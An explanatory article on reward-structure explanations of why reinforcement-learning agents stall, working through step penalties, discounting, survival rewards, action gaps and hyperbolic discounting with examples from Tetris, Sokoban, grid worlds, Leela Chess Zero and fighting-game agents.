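# Reward-structure explanations of stalling by reinforcement-learning agents

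## Stalling, reward and the cost of a wasted step

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot's surroundings, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more frequent. Programs trained this way sometimes waste time by pressing pause, standing still, or walking in a circle, even though useful moves are available. Some of the explanations researchers have offered rely only on the rewards, proposing that a wasted step lowered the reward little or not at all, or that it delayed a loss. Another explanation is that the program uses the extra steps to compute.

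Two cases show the difficulty. One program plays the Nintendo version of Tetris, and plays it badly. It piles up the falling blocks without completing a row, and just before the block that would end the game it pauses and never resumes. (This program searches through sequences of button presses and does not learn by reinforcement, but a trained agent can face the same choice.)

The other case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a neural network on the puzzle and found that it sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, usually near the start of a level. It receives a penalty for each of these steps.

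Pausing Tetris and moving in circles look much alike from the outside, since in both cases steps go by and the task gets no nearer to completion. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the circling as thought, and they have experiments to support this. A pause can also give a program time to search. In Tetris, the pause puts off a loss, but when the same program pauses Bubble Bobble in a bad position, it keeps sampling possible continuations and resumes once it finds a good one.

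### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the learning program. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. In Sokoban, the state is the layout of walls, boxes and player, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game or level.

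What training aims to increase is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less. If the rewards from some moment on are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return from that moment is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step until the reward arrives. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the outset if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting therefore tends to favour reaching a goal sooner. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction will end at the next step.

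Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so the return from a given state varies between attempts. The state's value under a given policy, written V, is the expected return from that state. A value can be negative. In a game where the only reward is −1 for a loss, a state from which the agent will almost surely lose, but not soon, has a value a little above −1.

Designers who want an agent to hurry often add a step penalty, a fixed negative reward of size c for every step. Many tasks also have a terminal reward, which the agent receives when the task itself ends the episode, for example with a win or a loss. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes these endings from timeouts, where the episode stops at a step limit. The Sokoban network, for example, trained with a limit that varied randomly between 91 and 120 steps. After either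 kind of ending, the agent earns nothing more in that episode.

Training starts with a nearly random policy. As the agent plays, the algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the return it had estimated for that state. It makes the action more probable in similar states if the return was higher than the estimate, and less probable if it was lower. Over many repetitions (two billion steps for the Sokoban network), this selects actions that raised the return, but the algorithm keeps no record of why they raised it. It also doesn't reliably remove every useless action, because training only weakly discourages an action that lowers the return very slightly.

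A non-progressive action is one that brings the task no nearer to completion, such as doing nothing or returning to the same square. Stalling is a run of non-progressive actions taken when progressive or episode-ending actions were available. The word implies no motive. The Sokoban network also goes round in circles after it has made a level unsolvable, until the time limit. That is not stalling by this definition, because by then no move could bring the level nearer to completion.

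### What one wasted step costs

Suppose an agent is in a state of value V, where V is the return it can expect if it goes on with the task at once. Suppose also that the world stays exactly as it is while the agent does nothing. If the agent acts now, it can expect V. If it wastes a step first, it pays the step penalty c and then stands in the same state one step later, so that the discount factor shrinks everything to come. It can then expect −c + γV. The cost of the wasted step is the difference:

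V − (−c + γV) = c + (1 − γ)V

The step penalty is the same everywhere, but the discounting term depends on what lies ahead. It changes sign with V because postponing gains or losses makes them smaller. The following results are for four values of V, with a penalty of c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

| V | Return if the agent acts now | Return after one wasted step | Cost of the wasted step |
|---|---|---|---|
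| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| −2 | −2.00 | −1.99 | −0.01 |

At V = −2 the cost is negative. Delay pays, even though the agent is paying a penalty for it.

The crossing point at −1 has a simple meaning. An agent that stalls for ever, with no time limit to stop it, collects −c at every step, and its return is

−c − γc − γ²c − … = −c/(1 − γ)

which here is −0.01/0.01 = −1. The cost formula can also take the form (1 − γ) × [V − (−c/(1 − γ))], that is, 1 − γ times the amount by which going on is better than never going on. So the sign flips exactly where going on with the task becomes worse than stalling for ever. (V has to mean the value of going on for this to work. If it included the option of stalling, it could never fall below the return from stalling, and the cost would never be negative.)

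Wasting k steps in a row lowers the return by (1 − γᵏ) × [V + c/(1 − γ)]. This quantity is negative for the agent at V = −2, so stalling raises its return. A hundred wasted steps raise it from −2 to about −1.37, and an endless stall raises it to −1. Each further step of delay raises it a little further. If one wasted step raises the return and the world does not change, the next one does too, because the agent is in the same state and faces the same comparison. An agent that stalls for this reason should therefore keep stalling until something external, such as a timeout, intervenes. Stalling for five steps and then playing well needs a different or additional explanation.

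Without discounting (γ = 1), a wasted step lowers the agent's return by c, whatever lies ahead, so an agent with any positive step penalty never gains by putting off a loss it cannot escape. With discounting but no step penalty (γ < 1, c = 0), the crossing point rises to zero, and the agent gains by delaying in every state of negative value. A designer who relies on discounting alone to make an agent finish quickly therefore also gives it an incentive to stall whenever it expects a negative return.

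In the Sokoban experiment, c was 0.1 and γ was 0.97, and the network received a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. The crossing point is therefore −0.1/0.03, or about −3.3. If we take V to be 4 at the start of a level that the network is likely to solve, a wasted step reduces the expected return by 0.1 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.22, about a fifth of the reward for placing a box. Circling there in itself lowers the expected return, which makes the case interesting.

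### Five explanations of a stall

The formula assumes that the environment does not change while the agent stalls, and that the agent's only gain from stalling is the delay itself. Real stalls may break either assumption, and the possible explanations can be grouped by which one fails.

Delay may cost an agent little or nothing. In a maze with a reward of 1 for getting out, no step penalty and no discounting, the cost of a wasted step is zero in every state. An agent that wanders for ten thousand steps before it finds the exit earns as much as one that walks straight there. A small cost can have a similar effect, and stalling can last a long time, because training has to detect the cost through noise. If returns vary by about 1 from episode to episode, averaging about 2,500 episodes brings the noise down to 0.02, the cost of a wasted step in the first row of the table.

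The cost of a wasted step may also be negative, meaning that the agent does better by delaying, and the Tetris pause looks like an example. Pardo and colleagues built a very small example, a grid with two rewarding goals where each move gives a reward of −1, standing still gives 0 and the episode ends after three steps. When their agent could observe how many steps remained, it learned to stay in place whenever it had too little time to reach a goal. With two steps left and both goals out of range, moving on both steps returns −1.99 (at their discount factor of 0.99), while standing still returns 0. Some environments go further and reward the agent for each step it survives, which makes c itself negative.

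A third possibility is that delay buys computation. Some networks carry an internal state from one step to the next, so that an idle step lets them process the same position again and perhaps arrive at a better move. Suppose that one such step raises the value of going on by an amount g. The agent then expects −c + γ(V + g), and the stall is worthwhile if

γg > c + (1 − γ)V

The right-hand side is again the cost of a wasted step. On this explanation, the agent gains more reward from stalling than it loses.

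Waiting can also be worthwhile because the world may change in the meantime. Pardo and colleagues describe a car behind a slow queue. Staying in the queue moves the car up one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. One place from the exit, with plenty of time and γ = 0.99, staying in the queue has an expected return of about 0.99, and overtaking about 0.90. The movement of the queue carries the driver towards the exit, though an onlooker might think the driver was stalling. A step that makes no visible progress can also provide information. Murphy gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. Turning round to look may be its best available step, even though it brings the exit no nearer.

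Finally, the policy may be badly learned. Training stops at some point, the network has limited capacity, and some states come up too rarely for the algorithm to correct what the agent does in them. The stall then lowers the return and has no benefit. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that most of the network's circles in their data are for computation, but accept that a small fraction could be accidental.

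A reward-structure explanation uses only rewards, discounting and the rules for ending an episode. Of the explanations for stalling, only free delay and profitable delay fit this definition. The computation explanation also depends on what happens inside the network during the stall, the changing-world explanation on a fact about the environment, and the bad-learning explanation on a fact about the training run.

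Several of the five explanations can apply to the same agent, or even to the same stall. Pardo and colleagues trained simulated bodies on standard movement tasks, without discounting and without telling the agent how much time remained. One agent learned to actively hold still and collect the bonus for staying alive. The bonus rewarded standing still, but the missing information about time had also disrupted the learning, and an agent that learned better would have moved and earned more reward.

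In the inequality above, the less reward an agent loses by delaying a step, the smaller the gain from computation needed to justify the delay. An agent could therefore most easily learn to idle in order to compute in an environment where idling loses almost no reward. Showing that a stall lost little reward does not rule out that the network was using it to compute.

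## Weak or missing step penalties

A wasted step lowers the agent's return by c + (1 − γ)V. This amount is sometimes exactly zero, and sometimes positive but smaller than the errors in what the agent has learned. It can also be negative if the environment rewards the agent for every step it survives. The agent appears to waste time in all three cases, but each needs a different fix. If the amount is zero, a tiny step penalty breaks the tie. If it is smaller than the learning errors, the designer has to increase it before it has much effect. If the agent earns a reward for surviving, the designer has to remove or offset that reward.

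### When every finishing time earns the same

In a standard textbook exercise, a designer trains a robot to escape a maze, with a reward of 1 for getting out, no other rewards and no discounting. After a while the robot stops getting better at escaping, and the designer has to work out why. A quick escape earns the same reward as a slow one, so the robot has no incentive to escape faster.

Each single delay in this maze is free, but never leaving is not, because it returns 0. This combination can trap a learning algorithm. Suppose the robot stands at the exit and can either leave, for a reward of 1, or wait, for a reward of 0, after which it stands in the same place. The value V of this state is the better of the two options:

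V = max(1, V)

The true answer is 1, but 2, 5 and every other number above 1 also satisfy the equation. If the algorithm starts from an estimate of 5, waiting looks worth 5 and leaving only 1. The robot waits, receives nothing, and updates its estimate to 0 + 5, which is 5 again, so it can wait for ever without correcting the estimate. With a penalty of 0.01 for each step, every wait lowers the estimate by 0.01, and after about 400 waits leaving looks better.

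This type of equation, which sets a state's value equal to the best action's reward plus the value that follows, is called a Bellman equation. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave a condition that rules out the trap. They consider an agent that must reach a destination at the lowest expected total cost, without discounting. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, and they allow costs of either sign. They call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability one from every starting state, and improper otherwise. Their condition is that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting state.

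If the condition holds and the number of actions is finite, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any initial estimate. Some proper policy is also optimal. When moves are deterministic, the requirement on improper policies means that every cycle that avoids the destination has a positive total cost.

In the maze, any step penalty, however small, satisfies this condition, because a fixed penalty repeated forever adds up to infinity. Without a penalty the condition fails, because a robot that never leaves incurs no penalty. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis note the same difficulty in problems where an agent incurs no cost until it chooses to stop. Never stopping is not optimal there, but its cost is finite, so their results no longer hold. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) studies problems with cycles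 whose total cost is zero or negative. The usual methods for computing an optimal policy may then fail to converge to the optimal cost, and a policy that never finishes may be optimal.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learned by playing against itself, may be an example of exact indifference. A win earns it one point however many moves it takes. In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a user of version 0.24.1 reported that the program gave pieces away for nothing in won endgames and played properly only when the fifty-move rule was about to apply. This rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Another user, in *Leela endgame training?*, described aimless play in a simple queen ending with only three pieces on the board. A contributor to *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly* argued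 that speed doesn't count, and that Leela would learn to mate earlier if a win in 80 moves scored more than a win in 100.

The fifty-move detail is the best evidence here, because delay puts the win at risk only as a draw approaches. A program that then wins promptly evidently had the skill to win earlier. But these are users' impressions of a few games, and the user who reported the queen ending suspected a fault in the program's link to its tablebases, which are databases of solved endgames. Leela also searches ahead before each move, so its play depends on more than what it learned from the reward.

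The developers later gave the network a "moves left" output, which predicts how many half-moves remain in the game (Haque, 2021). When choosing a move, the program can use this prediction to pick the shorter of two equally certain wins, but a win is still worth one point.

### How small penalties change the best policy

A step penalty can be large enough to break ties and still allow a lot of apparent idling. Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Making Complex Decisions* illustrates this with a well-known grid of three rows and four columns, which has one blocked square and two exits with rewards of 1 and −1. A robot's move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the robot hits a wall, it stays where it is. Every square other than an exit gives the same reward R, so a negative R is a step penalty.

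The best policy depends on R, and *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) lists some of the cases. It leaves out some intermediate values of R at which other policies are best.

| Reward per step, R | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and accept the risk of slipping into the −1 |
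| −0.04 | Prefer the safer route, but accept some risk next to the −1 exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of entering the −1 exit, even if that means walking into walls |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

The harshest penalty causes the opposite failure to stalling, in which the agent ends the episode early because continuing would lose too much reward. The agent starts walking into walls when the penalty is weakest. The next table shows the best move in each square for an R between −0.0221 and 0, in the orientation Gao uses.

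| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | ↓ (start) | ← | ← | ↑ |
| Middle row | ↓ | blocked | ← | exit, −1 |
| Bottom row | → | → | → | exit, +1 |

In the middle row, the robot next to the −1 exit pushes left into the blocked square. Four times out of five it stays where it is. Otherwise it slips up or down, never into the exit behind it, so it takes five steps on average to get away. The robot in the top right-hand corner pushes up into the outer wall and moves only when it slips left, which has probability 0.1, so it stays there for ten steps on average.

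If the robot tried to move left directly from the corner, it would succeed with probability 0.8, bounce off the wall with probability 0.1 and fall into the −1 exit with probability 0.1. It would leave the corner after 1.1 steps on average, but one time in nine it would leave by the −1 exit. Pushing against the wall instead takes about 8.9 more steps on average but removes that risk.

At R = −0.02, those extra steps reduce the expected return by 0.18. Removing the risk raises it by about 0.20, a ninth of the difference between the value of the next square, 0.79, and −1. At R = −0.04, the extra steps reduce the return by 0.36 and removing the risk raises it by 0.18, so the robot should move left. The two amounts are equal at R = −0.0221, the published boundary. The same method gives a boundary of about −0.0274 for the square beside the −1 exit.

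The policy is a table of arrows that an exact calculation shows to be optimal, so the stalling does not come from faulty learning or computation. A robot that follows the policy may bump into a wall ten times in a row. This is worthwhile because the penalty for each step is small and random slips eventually move the robot to safety. Because of those slips, the example also belongs with the cases in which the world changes while the agent waits.

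At R = 0, any route that avoids the −1 exit and eventually reaches the other exit has a value of 1, even if the robot first circles the blocked square a hundred times. The arrows in the table therefore show only one of many equally good policies.

### Time penalties in fighting games

Evidence from trained agents is less exact. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) trained agents for duels in the online game Blade & Soul. A duel lasts at most three minutes, and the agent acts ten times a second. It receives 10 for a win and −10 for a loss, along with rewards for changes in the two fighters' health. Oh and colleagues trained three versions with different fighting styles, varying the penalty for each step among other settings.

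| Version | Time penalty per step | Weight of own health to opponent's | Distance penalty | Average game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.008 | 5:5 | 0.002 | 66.6 s |
| Balanced | 0.004 | 5:5 | 0.0002 | 91.7 s |
| Defensive | 0 | 6:4 | 0 | 179.9 s |

The defensive version, which had no step penalty, almost always used the full three minutes. The cost formula gives a reason to expect this. One fighter's gain is the other's loss, so in an even fight the value of going on is near zero and discounting adds almost nothing to the cost of delay. Without a step penalty, the total cost of delay is therefore also near zero.

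But Oh and colleagues also changed two other settings. The defensive version's reward put more weight on its own health than on its opponent's, so an exchange of blows that hurt both fighters equally lowered its reward. That gave it a reason to avoid fighting regardless of the time penalty. The aggressive version also received a larger penalty for keeping its distance. The game lengths fit the weak-penalty explanation, but finding out how much of the difference comes from the time penalty would require an experiment that varied only that penalty. Poor learning is a less likely cause, since the defensive version won 63.2% of 1,000 games against an agent from ordinary self-play, while the aggressive version won 59.5%.

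An agent can also play a long game without being idle. In Blade & Soul, a skill becomes unavailable for a time after use, so a player may do well to save it. "No-op", the choice to use no skill, is the most common skill choice in records of human play. Oh et al. distinguish passive no-ops, when no skill is available, from active ones, when the agent could have used one. Only active no-ops can count as stalling, and some of those are good tactics.

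*Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI* (2022) reports a more direct observation. Its agents received a reward for winning, a negative reward for losing and a penalty of 1 per step, meant to stop them from stalling or repeating loops of actions. The researchers found by experiment that they needed the penalty to get "reasonable behaviour" from each agent. This comes close to a reward ablation, though "reasonable behaviour" covers more than not stalling.

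### Costs too small to learn

The value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The action gap in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the second-best. When the second-best action is to do nothing, the action gap is the expected return the agent loses by wasting a step.

Take a state with V = 1, c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, where the gap between the values of acting and waiting is 0.02. Suppose the errors in the agent's estimates of these values are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The agent then wrongly ranks waiting above acting in about 39% of such states. With a gap of 0.2, the figure would be about 0.2%.

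When the values of waiting and moving are nearly tied, a small estimation error can cause an endless stall as well as brief hesitation. Suppose an agent has no memory of earlier steps and always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If it wrongly estimates that waiting is better, it waits, remains in the same state and waits again. If training has ended and nothing in the environment changes, the agent never moves. It incurs the 0.02 penalty at each step and misses all the reward it could have earned.

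Bellemare and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, concluded from experiments that the gap is central to how well an agent performs when it acts on approximate values. They changed the Bellman update to widen the gap without changing which policy is best, and performance rose considerably. Their simplest version applies to actions that leave the state unchanged. It values such an action as if the agent will keep repeating it, while the usual update values it as if the agent will take it once and then act well. In the example, the value of waiting falls from 0.98 to −1, the return from stalling forever. The gap grows from 0.02 to 2, which is too wide for an error of 0.05 to change the agent's choice.

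Gaps also shrink when an agent acts more often. If the agent in the example makes a hundred decisions per second instead of one, with the same penalty and discounting per second, a full second of waiting still lowers the return by 0.02, but each wasted step lowers it by only about 0.0002. The agent then has to learn a difference a hundred times smaller at each decision, and the errors in its estimates may not shrink to match.

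*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (Tallec et al., 2019) showed that standard deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of every action, performs worse as time steps get shorter, even though an agent that can react faster should in principle do no worse. The effect of any single action approaches zero as the step does, so the values of all actions in a state converge. The paper's algorithm learns the differences between these values separately, on a scale that doesn't shrink with the step, and it coped much better with changes in step length.

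Agents trained to play the fighting game Blade & Soul had a similar problem. A character moves only a short distance in a tenth of a second, so one choice of direction hardly affects the fight. When Oh and colleagues let an agent choose a direction at every step, its movement never improved on random motion. It learned to approach and retreat when they made it keep each choice for ten steps, which worked best of the four durations they tried (1, 3, 5 and 10). Holding the choice helped partly because each decision had a larger effect. It also exposed the agent to more of the game, because an untrained agent chooses at random and rarely picks the same direction enough times in a row to get anywhere.

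Many training methods also deliberately make an agent's behaviour random. They add an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over several actions, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives. The entropy of a policy in a given state is

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each action and the sum runs over all of them. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. The bonus is αH, where α sets its strength.

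Suppose there are two actions, one that makes progress and one that wastes a step, with a gap of g between them. If the bonus applies only to the current choice, the policy with the highest total of expected value and bonus wastes the step with probability

1 / (1 + e^(g/α))

For a gap of 0.02, this is 12% at α = 0.01 and 45% at α = 0.1, the latter close to the 50% that a gap of zero would give at any α.

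If each step has a 12% chance of being wasted, an agent that needs 50 useful steps will waste about seven more. The chance that its next five steps are all wasted is only about 1 in 40,000. A moderate entropy bonus therefore scatters single wasted steps through an episode and seldom produces a long stall. Most of the waste should disappear if the trained agent always takes its most probable action.

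Some methods also count the entropy bonuses from future steps in the return, which rewards the agent for staying in the episode. With five actions and α = 0.01, an agent that chooses uniformly at random earns a bonus of 0.01 × ln 5 ≈ 0.016 at each step, which is more than a step penalty of 0.01.

### Rewards for surviving

Designers often give agents an explicit reward for each step they survive. This suits a task such as keeping a robot upright, where lasting longer is the aim, but it can discourage an agent from finishing a task that has an end point. If an agent receives b for every step, the step penalty c is −b, and a wasted step raises the return whenever b is greater than (1 − γ)V. With γ = 0.99 and a remaining value V of 1, any b above 0.01 is enough.

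It follows that adding a constant to every reward is not a neutral change. In a task that never ends, adding b to each reward raises the return of every policy by b/(1 − γ), and their order stays the same. When an episode ends after T steps, its return rises by

b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

or by bT without discounting, so longer episodes gain more. In the grid world, adding 0.05 to every reward turns a step reward of −0.04 into 0.01, and the exits become worth 1.05 and −0.95. The differences between the individual rewards are the same as before. The best policy, which used to head for the good exit, now never leaves.

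Designers can also introduce a survival reward by accident. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found one in a family of methods for imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a reward written by a designer. These methods train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. A common reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. The reward grows as the agent's steps become more like the expert's. It is also positive at every step, and the agent receives nothing after the episode ends.

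Kostrikov and colleagues describe a task with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. Because the expert never steps back from 2 to 1, the discriminator learns to give that step a reward of nearly zero. But the looping agent collects the reward for the step from 1 to 2 twice.

The other two rewards depend on how often the expert and the looping agent take each step. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps for both, so the discriminator's output D is 0.5 and the reward is about 0.30 (with logarithms to base 10). The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is about 0.48. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns about 0.77 and the looping route about 1.06. The expert's route would return more only if γ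 were below about 0.73, a far heavier discount than usual.

Their experiments show both sides of the bias. In one experiment, they fixed D at 0.5 for every step, so the agent received the same positive reward whatever it did and learned nothing from the expert. A simulated hopping robot still scored around 1,000 per episode, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than it achieved by copying the expert's actions. Staying upright is a large part of that task, and a constant reward for survival was enough to teach the robot to do it.

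The second set-up was a simulated robot arm that had to reach a chosen block in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. With the always-positive reward and 600 human demonstrations, the agent failed completely to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. Kostrikov and colleagues then had the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of fixing that reward at zero. The demonstrations end with the task complete, so the agent now received further reward after completing it, instead of none. With this change, the agent learned the tasks quickly.

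This experiment is close to a reward ablation on the rules for ending an episode, and it supports the claim that the missing reward after the end caused the failure. However, it measured whether the arm completed its task, not how often it looped, so the looping is only a prediction from the three-state example.

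## Discounting as a cost of delay

Many designers add no step penalty and rely on the discount factor γ alone to make an agent hurry. Each wasted step then reduces the agent's expected return, V, by (1 − γ)V. When V is positive, this is a loss of 1% if γ is 0.99. The percentage is the same in every state, so the incentive to hurry is proportional to V and is very weak when V is near zero.

### How the pressure fades with distance

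In a task with a single reward of 1 at the end, no step penalty and γ = 0.99, a state n steps from the reward has value 0.99ⁿ. Wasting a step there lowers the discounted return from that state by 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ.

| Steps to the reward | Value | Cost of one wasted step | Cost of 100 wasted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.0037 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0000004 | 0.00003 |

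Stalling early in a long task therefore reduces the discounted return very little. Wasting 100 steps when the final reward is 1,000 steps away reduces it by about 1/330 as much as wasting one step when the reward is 10 steps away. Rewards along the way weaken this effect, because V then depends on the next reward as well as the final one.

A tiny difference in return between acting now and delaying need not by itself prevent an algorithm from learning to act now. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) studied a row of 50 states in which the agent should always move left. A learner with a separate table entry for each state did well at every discount factor. When neighbouring states shared parameters, as they do in a neural network, performance collapsed once γ fell below some threshold. Multiplying every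 reward by 100 made all the action gaps 100 times larger but did not significantly change the result.

van Seijen and colleagues concluded that the trouble comes from how much the gaps differ between states. In the table above, the gap between acting and waiting is about 21,000 times larger at 10 steps than at 1,000. If the same parameters have to fit both states, an error too small to matter near the reward can reverse the agent's choice far from it. In support, they showed that learning the logarithms of values, which evens out the gaps, worked much better at low discount factors. Their agents chose between left and right, not between acting and waiting, but a near-tie with waiting should cause the same difficulty.

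### The discount factor as a chance of ending

Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends at the next step, so discounting can also be treated as a risk of termination. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes this conversion, which adds a terminal state that the agent can enter from anywhere. Rewards keep their full size however late they arrive, but the episode lasts at least t more steps with probability γᵗ. A reward t steps away therefore contributes γᵗ times its size to the expected total, which is its weight in the discounted return. If the rewards ahead are worth V, a wasted step exposes the agent to a 1 − γ chance of losing them all, which lowers the expected total by (1 − γ)V.

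If an episode has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, it lasts 100 steps on average at γ = 0.99. An agent 1,000 steps from its reward then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of reaching it. Stalling reduces the agent's expected reward very little because that expected reward is already so small.

Most environments have no such risk, and designers choose γ for other reasons. Van Seijen and colleagues note that the real aim is often an undiscounted total, such as a game's score, and that discounting only makes the optimisation easier. Jarboui and Akakzia (2022), in *Delayed Geometric Discounts*, warn that values very close to 1 can make the computation severely unstable. But the algorithm trains the agent on the discounted return whatever the designer's reason, so the agent still learns to give up reward to save time.

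A maze in Jarboui and Akakzia's paper has a reward of 1 in one arm and 0.9 in another. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 11 steps discounts the larger reward to below 0.9, so an agent that starts 11 steps nearer to the smaller reward should go there instead. In one of van Seijen and colleagues' tasks, an agent has 12 steps to collect a large and a small object. The best policy under discounting collects both if γ is low, picking up the small object on the way to the large one, but with a high γ it goes to the large object first, and the longer route leaves too little time for the small one.

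Raising γ can weaken the incentive to hurry when the reward is near and strengthen it when the reward is far away. If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the discounted return lost to one wasted step shrinks by a factor of about nine when the reward is 10 steps away, but grows by a factor of about 850 when it is 1,000 steps away. For a reward of 1 at distance n, this loss is largest when γ = n/(n + 1), and for large n that maximum is only about 0.37/n. No choice of γ can therefore create a strong incentive to hurry early in a very long task with a single reward at the end.

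### What a step penalty adds

Suppose the agent pays a penalty c on each of the n steps before a final reward r. Putting the value of this state into the cost formula gives

cost of a wasted step = γⁿ[c + (1 − γ)r]

Without discounting, a one-step delay reduces the return by c at every distance from the reward. With discounting, the penalty also discourages stalling less as the distance n grows, because a delay adds one more penalty at the end of the sequence, where its weight is γⁿ. The next table compares three designs for a final reward of 1.

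| Steps to the reward | Discounting only (γ = 0.99) | Penalty only (c = 0.01, γ = 1) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.01 | 0.0073 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000004 | 0.01 | 0.0000009 |

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) reports figures that fit this formula. The agent had to walk along a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95. The action gap was 0.0024 with a reward of 1 at the goal, 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 per step, and 0.0509 with both. Each gap is the return lost by wasting a step at a distance of 59 from the goal. The penalty gives a much wider gap than the goal reward, but discounting over that distance reduces the penalty's effect from 1 to less than 0.05.

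The penalty also helps early in training. If an agent has never reached the goal and its estimates all start at zero, discounting does not push it to act faster. It wanders at random until it finds the goal by accident, and Sowerby and colleagues cite a proof that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. A step penalty slightly lowers the agent's estimate of each action it tries, which pushes it towards actions it has not tried. In the chain, their agents learned faster with the penalty than with the goal reward alone.

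An undiscounted penalty discourages delay well even in states far from the final reward, but it does not grow with the size of that reward. If the final reward is 100 instead of 1, the discounting cost at 10 steps rises from 0.009 to 0.9, while the penalty remains 0.01. Over long distances, the penalty can also make an early exit attractive, as the harshest penalties do in the grid world. At 0.01 per step, 1,000 steps add up to a penalty ten times the final reward in the table.

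### Agents that keep putting a task off

Exponential discounting multiplies the value of all later rewards by γ for each step they are delayed, whether the delay comes now or in a hundred steps. If the agent prefers one future plan to another, it will still prefer that plan when the time comes. This property is called time consistency, and among discount functions that depend only on how far away a reward is, only the exponential has it.

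The best-known alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steep the discounting is. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the preference reversals it allows. Many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365 days.

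An agent that discounts this way and replans at each step can put off a task forever. Suppose k = 1, and at each step the agent can either take a reward of 4 or work. Working for six steps in a row earns a reward of 100 on the sixth. These are three of its possible plans for the next seven steps.

| Plan | Value at the moment of planning |
|---|---|
| Work for six steps, then take a 4 | 100/6 + 4/7 = 17.2 |
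| Take a 4, then work for six steps | 4 + 100/7 = 18.3 |
| Take a 4 at every step | 10.4 |

The best plan is to take a reward of 4 and then start work. One step later, the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so it makes the same plan. It takes the 4 every time and so follows the plan it ranked last.

An exponential discounter may also never start, but it would plan never to start, because if it prefers one delay, it also prefers every further one. Both agents delay only because waiting earns an immediate reward. If waiting earned nothing, the hyperbolic agent would start at once, because 100/6 is more than 100/7. Hyperbolic discounting therefore leads to procrastination only if waiting brings an immediate gain or working has an immediate cost.

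Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues tested a similar choice in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017). AIμ is a theoretical agent that knows exactly how its environment works and picks the actions with the highest expected return. They approximated it with a search that samples possible futures up to ten steps ahead. Because the agent had nothing to learn, learning errors could not explain its behaviour. The agent could take a reward of 4 at any step, or choose the other action six times in a row and receive 1,000.

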